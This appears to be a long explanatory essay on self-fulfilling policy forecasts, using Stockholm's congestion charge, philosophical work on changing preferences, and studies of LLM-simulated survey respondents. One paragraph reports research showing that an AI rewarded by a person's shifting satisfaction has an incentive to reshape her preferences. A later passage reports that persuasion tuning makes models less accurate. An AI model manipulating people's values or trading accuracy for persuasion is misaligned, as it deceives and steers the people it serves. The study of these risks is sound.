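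Eliasson estimates that respondents failed to notice more than half of the shift in their own attitudes. An analyst therefore can't rely on residents to tell her whether her forecast changed their minds.

### Living with a charge and hearing that people come to like it

An optimistic forecast probably did not cause the rise in support for Stockholm's congestion charge, because residents had heard mostly gloomy ones. Streetsblog NYC's *Congestion Pricing Was Unpopular in Stockholm Until People Saw It in Action* (2017) mentions "doomsday predictions" from the local media and the charge's opponents. These predictions may even have increased support, because residents who had been told to expect chaos may have counted ordinary morning traffic as a success.

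There is better evidence that experience mattered. *Determinants of congestion pricing acceptability* (2014) reports that attitudes in Stockholm were similar to those in Helsinki and Lyon before the charge. Afterwards, attitudes in Stockholm were much more favourable, and its charge was the only difference between the cities that could explain this. But "experience" here covers everything that came with the charge, including more favourable newspaper coverage, the parties that changed sides, and a deal to spend the revenue on a new road around the city.

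Frondel, Helmers and Sommer (2025), in *Fostering the Acceptance of Congestion Charges*, tested whether telling people about the effects of congestion charges changes their approval of them. They surveyed 15,822 people in seven European countries and randomly divided them into three groups. One group read that charges had reduced traffic problems elsewhere, another read that charges had become more popular after cities adopted them, and the third read neither. All of them then said whether they approved of a hypothetical charge. Compared with the third group, people who had read about traffic were 9.3% more likely to approve, and people who had read about rising popularity were 7.1% more likely.

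These are relative increases, so if 40% of the third group approved, reading about popularity would raise the figure to about 43%. The rise in Stockholm from 34% to 53% was a relative increase of 56%, about eight times as large. But reading one paragraph in an online survey is a weak treatment, and a city's official forecast would get far more attention.

The experiment also measured approval before anyone had lived with a charge. It shows that a forecast of approval can affect whether people want to adopt a policy, but it did not test whether the forecast affects their verdict two years later, which is what R(a) describes. A city could measure that by sending the forecast to a random half of its residents before a trial and comparing the two halves afterwards. Neighbours would talk to one another, though, so the gap would probably understate the forecast's effect. The rise in approval among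 residents who did not receive the forecast would show the combined effect of living with the charge and whatever else had changed in the city.

Hearing that most people approve may also change what seems proper. Lowe reports a similar explanation of why economics students contribute less to common funds. Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton argued in 2005 that training in economics strengthens students' belief that self-interest is common, appropriate and desirable, and that students then act on this belief. None of the studies they relied on had tested the middle step, the change in belief.

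Stockholm's record has since been used as a forecast for other cities. In 2017 Eliasson described it to an audience in New York and advised worried officials there to go ahead. That advice may be right, but one city's experience is weak evidence for predicting approval in another. According to *The Swedish Congestion Charges*, support was rising in Stockholm while it was falling in Gothenburg, which introduced a charge in 2013. *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that support rose at first in both cities, then fell slightly after they revised their schemes. *Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging*, a study of Bergen, warns that researchers have concentrated on the successes. Edinburgh and Manchester rejected charges in referendums, so nobody knows whether their residents would have come to support them.

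### Which self should judge

Suppose the forecast is right, and most residents who oppose the charge today would be glad of it in two years. It is not obvious whether their later approval is a reason to adopt it. Philosophers have asked the same question about individuals whose choices change their values.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive because they adjust to what is available without the person choosing or noticing the adjustment, and he thought that satisfying them counts for less. He contrasted them with preferences that people learn by trying both alternatives. Adaptive preferences tend to reverse when a person's options change back, but learned ones do not.

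Stockholm happened to run something like this test. The city switched the charge off at the end of July 2006, traffic returned almost to its old level, and seven weeks later a majority voted to bring the charge back. Voters could have kept the charge off, so at least some of the new support looks like learning rather than acceptance of something unavoidable. We can't confidently attribute the later rise to 70% to learning, because the charge was permanent by then.

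L. A. Paul raised a different difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some choices teach a person things she could not have learned any other way and also change what she cares about. In one of Paul's examples, a person has to decide whether to become a vampire. Her friends who have become vampires all say they love it, but becoming vampires changed the values they judge it by. A congestion charge is a much milder change, but a forecast that 70% of residents will approve of it raises the same problem, because it predicts what residents will think after the charge has changed them.

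Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes, as a compromise, that a person should value each option by a weighted average of how her past, present and future selves would value it. In an example that leaves out past selves, the city might show a resident who opposes the charge either a plain preview of life with it or a glowing one, and she rates each result out of ten.

| | By her present standards | By her standards in two years |
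|---|---|---|
| No charge | 6 | 6 |
| Charge, after a plain preview | 4 | 7 |
| Charge, after a glowing preview | 4 | 9 |

By her present standards the city should not adopt the charge, but by her later standards it should. If the two selves count equally, the charge scores 5.5 after the plain preview and 6.5 after the glowing one, and it needs more than 6 to win. The choice of preview therefore still changes the result, even though the streets are identical in both cases. After the plain preview, the charge wins only if her later self gets more than two-thirds of the weight, but after the glowing preview it needs only more than two-fifths.

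An AI system that learned to please this resident would face the same choice of standard. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies such systems. It extends the usual mathematical model of a reward-maximising AI so that the AI's actions can also change the person's reward function, which represents how much she values each result. A system that maximises her satisfaction by whatever standards she holds at each moment has an incentive to change those standards. In the example, it would choose the glowing preview, because that leads to years at 9 instead of 7. A system that keeps to her original standards has no such incentive, but it would also never recommend the charge, no matter how glad of it she would have been.

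Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either allowed influence that people would object to or was too cautious to be very useful. One objective judges results by the standards a person would have developed if the AI had done nothing. For the charge, this could be the rating a resident would give after living with it for two years without having seen a preview. If that rating were 7, the system would recommend the charge and would not score higher by showing her a glowing preview. This seems the most promising standard for a city, but somebody has to estimate the rating. It also gives full weight to every other influence on her, including newspapers and neighbours.

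### When two forecasts would both come true

Several fixed points make this problem worse. Suppose the residents of another city influence one another's opinions. If the analyst forecasts that 35% would approve of the charge after adoption, 35% would approve, and if she forecasts 65%, 65% would. The council adopts the charge only if a majority would approve, so her choice between the two forecasts decides the policy. If she publishes 35%, the council drops the charge, and nobody finds out that a forecast of 65% would have been equally accurate.

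The choice is easy for a bank run, because almost everyone prefers a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance. A forecaster who tried to stay neutral by tossing a coin between the two figures would make the average chance of a run 50%, when choosing the lower figure would have kept it at 10%.

The choice is much harder for the charge, because people disagree about which outcome is better. Residents' later preferences can't settle it, since most residents will prefer whichever outcome the forecast leads to. If the analyst publishes 65%, most will be glad to have the charge, and if she publishes 35%, most will be glad that the council dropped it. Publishing whichever figure is closer to today's level of support would favour residents' current views over their later ones, and drivers who would pay over pedestrians who wouldn't. Whoever picks the figure, or the rule for picking it, has to make a value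 judgement, because accuracy alone can't decide between the two forecasts.

### Whether a modeller may aim to influence people

The philosophers Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard wrote in 2022 that performativity "is never a legitimate purpose for a model". In an essay of his own, Winsberg argues that governments need models to compare the costs and benefits of different actions. If modellers produce a frightening projection because they have already decided that people should stay at home, the comparison becomes circular and the modellers' values replace the public's.

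This is a strong argument against exaggeration. In the first city of this section, an analyst who published 80% to promote the charge would raise approval to 71%, but would mislead everyone who relied on her figure. The argument is weaker when two forecasts are both correct. Winsberg proposes instead aiming only for the most accurate projection, but the analyst can't use that rule to choose between publishing 35% and 65%.

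Van Basshuysen and colleagues take a middle position. They think it is acceptable to count a model's good influence in its favour afterwards, but not to build or choose a model for the sake of its influence, which they call "wishful modelling". They compare the model to a doctor who tells a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years unless he changes his habits. If he changes them and lives, nobody thinks less of the doctor for being unable to prove that he would otherwise have died.

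Ortmann (2025), in *Performative Paternalism*, points out that the example doesn't fit the rule, since the doctor warns the patient in order to change what he does. Her attempt to influence him is acceptable because she makes it openly and he has come to her for advice. Ortmann also doubts that modellers who foresee an effect can responsibly ignore it until afterwards.

Donal Khosrowi, one of van Basshuysen's co-authors, later proposed a principle he called orthogonality, which says that modellers should make choices they would still make if they changed their minds about which social outcome was desirable. This would rule out exaggerating for a cause, but it would allow a coin toss between two correct forecasts. Ortmann objects that putting accuracy ahead of foreseeable effects is itself a value judgement. Khosrowi similarly points out that modellers who build people's reactions into the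 model, as in the fixed-point approach, improve its accuracy but still select one outcome over others.

Ortmann separates four possible wrongs in using a forecast to steer people:

- The forecaster hides what she is doing.
- She takes on a role that nobody gave her.
- She misrepresents the thing she is describing.
- She imposes an outcome that some of the people affected do not want.

Ortmann then argues that steering is sometimes unavoidable. His main example is the "tragedy of the commons", a model in which every country gains by continuing to emit greenhouse gases whatever the others do. In 2014 the IPCC expressed high confidence that climate change has this structure. Kopec suggests that governments that believe this may give up on cooperation and so make it true. If that is happening, scientists can keep using the model, replace it or say nothing, and each option affects what governments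 do. Ortmann concludes that at least one of these choices must be justified, even though scientists would be making it on other people's behalf.

The argument shows that scientists in this position can't avoid having an influence, but not that they should decide alone how to use it. Ortmann considers having them disclose the effect and seek public approval, but sets this aside partly because a summary for policymakers has no room for such an explanation. This reason is unconvincing for a forecast with two fixed points, which a sentence or two could explain. An analyst could tell the council privately that 35% and 65% would each come true, and the council could decide by an open vote how to choose between such figures. She would then be hiding nothing and would have a mandate. Since the published figure would also be correct, three of the four wrongs would largely disappear. The fourth would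 remain because some residents would lose the vote, as in any democratic decision.

King and Mertens might reply that disclosure defeats the purpose. They argue that when everyone involved knows a prediction is meant to make itself true, it becomes a step towards shaping the result and is no longer a prediction. That may be so, but the disclosed forecast can still work. Depositors who know that the newspaper chose 10% over 90% to keep people calm also know that other depositors have read 10%, which gives each of them a reason to leave their money in the bank.

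### Accurate forecasts that do harm

A forecaster who chooses badly between self-fulfilling forecasts cannot see the mistake in her results. King and Mertens illustrate this with police captains who receive daily predictions of where crime will be high. None of them knows that a software fault has made the predictions almost random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted places, where they record more crime than they otherwise would, so the predictions look good and the captain has no reason to look for a fault. Another uses the predictions only to share out the difficult shifts and leaves the number of officers in each place unchanged. She soon notices that the predictions are no better than chance. A third sends officers away from the predicted places to spare them stress. Officers then record less crime in those places, and she also notices that something is wrong with the predictions.

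An analyst who forecasts approval can be in the first captain's position. Suppose a spreadsheet error leads her to publish a forecast of 70% in the city where R(a) = 0.39 + 0.4a. Approval turns out to be 67%, and she concludes that her method works well, although only 55% would have approved without her forecast.

In medicine the harm can be much greater. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) studied models that guide treatment. They mention small-cell lung cancer, for which doctors have scores designed to spare patients with a poor outlook from burdensome treatment. Suppose a hospital has always treated everyone, and that 60% of patients in group A and 40% in an equally large group B survive for a year. It adopts a model that correctly predicts these rates, and then treats only patients whose predicted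 chance of survival is above 50%. Group B now goes untreated and its one-year survival rate falls to 20%, so twenty more of every hundred patients in that group die within a year.

Hospitals often check such a model by measuring its discrimination, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen survivor higher than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Here discrimination rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because withholding treatment has widened the gap between the groups. Someone who looked only at this measure would conclude that the model had improved.

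A calibration check would show a problem at first, because the model still predicts 40% survival for group B and only 20% survive. But if the hospital retrains the model on the new data, the new model will predict 20%, the doctors will keep withholding treatment, and the predictions will match the results. In the terms used earlier, the retrained model is performatively stable.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that good calibration both before and after deployment is no reason to favour a model. They considered a hospital that had previously treated either every patient or none, and a model that sorts patients into two groups. If the model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either neither group's treatment has changed or the change made no difference to the outcome. A model that helps patients may therefore look worse after deployment. For example, this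 can happen when a model's warnings lead staff to prevent patients from returning to hospital.

A hospital can still discover that a prediction has caused harm by counting deaths, because the prediction does not change what counts as a death. A council that judges its congestion charge only by public approval has no such fixed measure, but it could also record results that don't depend on opinion, such as journey times or illness. Frondel and colleagues note that asthma among young children fell during Stockholm's trial, while most residents were still making up their minds about the charge.

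## Building and checking AI previews that people will act on

A council that wants to know how residents would judge a congestion charge can now ask simulated residents. A large language model, an AI system trained on huge amounts of text, answers for each one, and an analyst turns the answers into a preview of life with the charge. Rerunning the simulation costs little, so the analyst could also test how people would react to the preview before publishing it. That test is useful only if simulated residents react to information roughly as real ones do, and most of the evidence on this is discouraging.

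### How simulated residents produce a preview

The simplest simulated person is a line in a prompt that gives an age, a sex, an income and a political leaning. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave the model much more information about each person, and many later studies build on their work. An AI voice interviewer spoke to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on social issues. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the interview transcript, the survey answers or both into the prompt, told the model to imitate that person, and asked a question whose answer they had withheld.

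The analyst combines the answers using ordinary survey weighting. If people under 30 make up 20% of a city but 40% of the simulated sample, she halves the weight of their answers and raises everyone else's by a third. She then adds up the weighted answers to get the share who would approve of the charge. The model can also expand individual answers into a description of, say, a night nurse's journey to work.

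Other simulations model groups rather than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) describes a model trained on more than 12 million published results for groups, such as the share of women over 60 in one country who gave each answer to a survey question. The model starts from a reference figure, usually the national result, and predicts how far a group differs from it. On recent opinion surveys of kinds it had seen in training, it predicted the direction of group differences correctly 84% of the time.

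### How closely simulations match real people

Park and colleagues have since revised their study, using the 2026 model Claude Opus 5.5. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, simulations with both interviews and survey answers matched participants' own answers 72.8% of the time. Simulations with only demographic details matched 60.4%, barely better than always guessing the most common answer. Participants who retook the survey two weeks later repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, so 72.8% is fairly close to the practical maximum. The extra detail did not help predict people's choices in the economic games, where no prompted simulation did better than the sample average. This suggests that such simulations may also be poor at forecasting how drivers would respond to a fee.

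Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested simulations on less familiar questions. They used "digital twins", in which a model imitates a specific person using that person's answers to more than 500 questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that twins made from the same data had earlier reached 71.7% accuracy but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested. Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. The full twins were no more accurate than simulations given only demographic details. Across people, the twins' answers correlated with the real answers at only 0.20 on average.

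A council cares more about the average than about individuals, but the averages were wrong too, by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues note that asking about ten real people would give a similar error. On a yes-or-no question that splits a city evenly, an error of that size is about 18 percentage points. Park and colleagues' best simulations had less than half that error, perhaps because they used a newer model or the survey questions were closer to what people had discussed in their interviews. Questions about a congestion charge that nobody has lived with are probably more like the unfamiliar ones.

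An analyst also needs to predict how opinions change. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the best simulations overstated effect sizes by a median factor of 4.9, but simulated and real effect sizes were still highly correlated across the experiments (0.92). Five experiments are too few to support a firm conclusion, but simulations may be better at ranking two previews by how much they would change opinions than at estimating the size of either change.

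*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using a model to predict the results of 30 classic social experiments. One asked the model directly which way an intervention would push the outcome. The other had the model simulate the participants and measured the difference between conditions. The best model scored 0.847 for predicting the direction when asked directly, but only 0.453 when it simulated the participants. Simulations did worse when the intervention worked through a longer chain of causes.

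Zheng and colleagues also show that a simulation can reproduce each person's behavior accurately and still get the group's wrong. Suppose two people each pick heads or tails at random, and the second learns the first one's pick before they choose again. The first repeats her pick. If the second copies it, they always match, and if he picks the opposite, they never do. Each picks heads half the time in both cases, so an analyst who checked only individual choices would miss the difference. Residents who read a forecast of one another's opinions are in a similar position. An analyst could therefore also ask the model directly how publishing a forecast would affect approval, and be wary if the simulation predicts the opposite effect.

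### Whether the simulated people had read the preview

A simulation of residents who have read no forecast predicts how they would judge the charge if the council kept its forecast private. If the council publishes that forecast, residents who read it may judge the charge differently from the simulated ones.

Successful simulations of past events avoid this problem because nobody could have read them before the event. *FlockVote* (2025) simulated 1,000 voters in each of seven swing states in the 2024 US presidential election and matched the winner in every state except Nevada. But it appeared after the election, so we can't tell from its accuracy how voters would have reacted to it. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) is closer to the council's problem, since its simulated residents vote in referendums on transport policy in Chicago and Houston. It leaves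 a comparison with real residents' preferences to future research.

Imam forecast how passengers will respond when a city closes part of its metro for several months and runs buses instead. The simulation, which used a standard planning estimate as its reference, predicted that 11.8% of affected riders would change their behaviour; the estimate alone gave 9.3%. The simulated riders respond to their own delays but not to the forecast. If the transport authority announced that many riders would switch to cars, some might expect traffic jams and take the bus instead. The simulated riders' choices also do not yet change crowding or travel times for anyone else. Imam, whose company sells the simulation, calls adding this feedback between behaviour and crowding the next milestone.

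In a few studies, simulated people see something before giving their views. In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025), simulated voters see a campaign message just before they say how likely they are to vote, while a control group sees none. An analyst could use the same design but show a forecast instead of the message.

The closest test against real people uses a 2017 citizens' panel in South Korea that considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) used six models to simulate 498 respondents from the panel's first survey. Among real panel members who took a side, support for resuming construction rose from 57.0% to 59.3% after they received presentations and study materials. Simulated support started between 29% and 89%, depending on the model.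 It fell in five of the six models, by up to 28 points, after the simulated members read short summaries of both sides' arguments.

The summaries were less detailed than the real materials, which may explain part of the gap. They also contained arguments about reactors rather than a forecast of the panel's own opinion. Even so, most of these models would have led an analyst to get the direction of the response wrong.

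Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) got somewhat better results in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each, then simulated every participant with six models. Five of the models showed no significant overall bias towards one side when the prompt included the person's real starting view, but all six were significantly biased without it. The simulated people also changed their minds too often and by too little, and most models placed too many of them in the neutral middle. These errors matter to a council that counts approval, because a small shift across the midpoint is enough for an opponent to be counted as a supporter.

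### Putting the preview into the simulation

An analyst who wants to predict the audience that will exist after publication could take these steps:

1. Forecast approval under each option, as if nobody will read the forecast.
2. Put the resulting preview into every simulated resident's prompt and ask for their verdict again.
3. Put the new figure into the preview, and repeat until the forecast and the simulated response agree.
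4. Start again from other figures, and report every forecast that agrees with its own response.
5. Publish one of these forecasts together with the response it assumes.

Suppose the first step gives 50% approval for a congestion charge. The analyst adds a forecast of 50% to the prompts, and simulated approval rises to 56%, because hearing that half the city would approve reassures some doubters. When she changes the forecast to 56%, approval rises to 58.4%, and repeating the process brings it close to 60%. She publishes 60% and explains that about 10 points of it come from people's reaction to the forecast.

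She could also run the simulation for forecasts of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and look for where the response crosses the forecast. This can reveal fixed points that repeated revision would miss. In a simulation, she can also try figures she does not believe without misleading anyone, which is difficult for forecasters who learn from real outcomes.

Researchers routinely take the first step. They have tried something like the second with arguments and campaign messages, but none of the studies above gave simulated people a forecast of their own verdict. Traffic engineers have worked on the third for many years. *Volatile Decision Dynamics* describes measuring how drivers react to route advice, then repeatedly calculating the resulting traffic and revising the advice until the two agree, if they ever do. DynaMIT, one such system, generates guidance for drivers in real time. *Deep Learning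 Based Proactive Multi-Objective Eco-Routing Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains that DynaMIT's predicted travel times depend on those from the previous iteration. But drivers choose a route every day, so engineers can correct a bad model of their reactions much faster than a council can.

For previews of this kind, the last two steps are still proposals. Bengio and colleagues suggested searching for fixed points and choosing among them by published criteria. *SAVE 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), a plan for a worldwide prediction platform, recommends showing several scenarios side by side and phrasing forecasts as conditional on what people do. Neither paper reports testing its proposal on a real audience.

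The validation studies suggest that the analyst should start from a real survey and use the simulation only to estimate how far the preview would move people. Imam's model shows why. Without a reference figure, it predicted that 45% of riders would change their behaviour, and its answers barely depended on the length of the delay. The studies also suggest returning to the real starting opinions in every round, to avoid what Pohl and colleagues call "simulation drift", in which each round begins from the last round's simulated opinions and moves further from anything a real person thinks.

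The analyst should also repeat the question without the preview, and attribute to the preview only the change beyond what this control run shows. When Jang and colleagues asked simulated people the same questions again, with no discussion in between, 16% of answers changed in their main model and up to 30% in others. Finally, she should use several unrelated models. Zhang and colleagues point out that forecasters who rely on similar AI models share blind spots, so a forecast and a simulated response from the same model may agree because both are wrong in the same way.

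### How strongly people may respond

People have more reason to act on a forecast if they trust the forecaster. Zhang and colleagues report that, as of 2026, AI systems consistently beat the general public in open forecasting tournaments, are roughly level with active human forecasters and are catching up with teams of top professionals. They cite another source for this result, and they have a stake in it because their platform depends on it. If it is right, AI forecasts may influence people more than they do now. But skill in tournaments does not show that a system can predict its own influence, because a tournament forecast usually has little effect on the event.

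Written information has so far changed real people's views only modestly. The Korean panel shifted by 2.3 points after its presentations and study materials, and most of Pohl and colleagues' participants kept their original view after reading the comments. Reading that congestion charges become more popular also had only a small effect in Frondel and colleagues' survey. These results suggest that a leaflet containing a forecast would change approval by a few points.

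An AI system that talks with residents about the charge could have a larger effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Special training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A company that tuned its preview to win residents over could therefore strengthen their response to the forecast while giving them less accurate information about the charge.

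How people respond to a preview also depends on what else they have read. Nechepurenko expects a market price to influence people most when there is no competing poll or expert consensus. By the same reasoning, a preview might have more influence in a small town with no other forecasts than in a national debate with many polls. An analyst would be unwise to apply an estimate from one setting, or from a leaflet, to a conversational preview in another.

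### Freezing and scoring the forecast

The first safeguard is to commit to the forecast before anyone knows the outcome. Imam did this for the metro closure by recording a hash, a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes, so anyone with the file can later check that the forecast and its scoring rule haven't changed. A hash also lets an analyst keep a figure secret and later prove she predicted it, so a council could publish 60% and record only a hash of its private estimate of 50%.

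Even with a hash, a forecaster can seal twenty forecasts and reveal only the best. She should therefore list every forecast publicly when she makes it. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar rule for revised forecasts, which would appear as new versions while the old ones stay on record.

Short-term forecasts are easier to check because fewer people can react before the result is known. In early May 2021, Kucharski and his colleagues forecast that the Delta variant would make up most sequenced Covid-19 cases in Britain by the middle of the month, provided that it spread as fast as they estimated and reopening went ahead as planned. They could test this within weeks. A council could forecast traffic in the first month of a charge. An accurate forecast would support its traffic model but provide little evidence about approval two years later.

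For longer horizons, forecasters can score only the scenarios whose assumptions turned out close to the truth. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked many teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead under the same scenarios, such as high or low vaccination combined with a more or a less transmissible variant. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response under uncertainty* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) found that the scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average before new variants made them unrealistic. During those periods, a combination of all the models was consistently more reliable than any single model, and outcomes fell within its stated ranges about as often as they should have.

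A council could treat readership as one of its assumptions. It might publish one projection for a city where most residents have read the preview and another for a city where few have, then survey residents to find out which applied. It should decide in advance how closely a scenario's assumptions must match what happened, or its analysts could excuse any bad projection by saying its scenario didn't apply. Two years is also a long time to project public opinion compared with 22 weeks.

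### Showing the preview to some people first

None of these checks shows how much of the outcome came from publishing the preview. To measure that, the council needs people who have not seen the preview. Suppose the council adopts the charge and sends the preview, with its forecast of 60% approval, to a randomly chosen panel of residents but not to a second panel, and the two panels never talk to each other. After two years, it asks both panels whether they approve of the charge.

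| | Simulation | Real panels |
|---|---|---|
| Approval without the preview | 50% | 50% |
| Approval after a preview forecasting 60% | 60% | 58% |
| Effect of the preview | 10 points | 8 points |

Judged against the people who read it, the forecast missed by only 2 points. But the preview itself supplied 8 of the 58 points.

The comparison also shows that the error came from exaggerating how residents would react to the preview, since the simulation was right about residents who had not read it. Another simulation might have predicted 59% without the preview and 60% with it. Its prediction with the preview would also have missed by 2 points, but it would have been wrong by 9 points about residents' views without the preview and by 7 about the preview's effect.

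An analyst who understands residents less well can even publish the more accurate forecast. Suppose each percentage point in the published forecast adds 0.4 points to real approval, and 50% would have been correct had the forecast stayed private. An analyst who published 50% would have seen 54% approve, a miss of 4 points. One who published 60% would have seen 58% approve, a miss of 2 points. A published forecast of about 57% would have matched the result.

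The council would need about 600 people in each panel to detect an 8-point effect reliably. Panels of that size could show that the preview had an effect, but not that the simulation had overstated it. Distinguishing a true effect of 8 points from a predicted 10 would take about 9,700 people in each panel.

The two panels measure only the effect of publishing 60%. To measure the effect of other figures, the council would have to show different figures to different people, but it should not show anyone a figure it does not believe. If two good models produce different forecasts, such as 57% and 63%, it could show each forecast to a randomly chosen half of a panel and name the model that produced it. The forecast would then vary at random, which is one of the conditions under which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues can separate a prediction's influence from everything else. Because the preview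 can change approval, which is itself a standard for judging the policy, the council should also compare the panels' journey times.

The council could instead stagger the release, publishing the preview in ten randomly chosen districts in January and in the other ten in July. For six months, opinion in the later districts would show roughly what people think without the preview. This may be easier to defend than keeping the preview from some residents for two years, but the comparison ends in July, long before the verdict the council wants to predict.

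### Neighbours and national decisions

In a real city, people in the two panels would talk to each other. Suppose reading the preview raises a resident's chance of approving by 6 points, and every resident's chance also rises by a quarter of the average increase across the city. If everyone reads the preview, approval rises from 50% to 58%. If half the city reads it, approval is 57% among readers and 51% among everyone else. The trial would therefore show a 6-point effect, although publishing the preview to everyone would raise approval by 8 points. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues leave such spillovers to future work.

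Randomising whole towns reduces the problem, since people talk less across town boundaries. But residents of one town share the same roads, newspapers and mayor, so 600 people in two towns provide much less information than 600 people randomised individually. The council would need many towns with similar charges. Few countries have that many, and national media would carry the forecast to every town.

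A single national decision is even harder to check. If a government introduces road pricing everywhere on the same day and every newspaper reports its preview, no group remains to show what approval would have been without the preview. The government could run a trial by sending the preview to a random sample a few weeks early and asking how they expect to judge the policy. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists studies that compare simulated treatment effects with real ones, and a trial like this would allow the same comparison for a preview. But it would measure only people's first reaction, before anyone had paid the charge or heard the national debate about it. Two years later, the government could report that its forecast of 60% approval was off by 2 points, but not whether publishing the forecast had added 8 points to approval or none.
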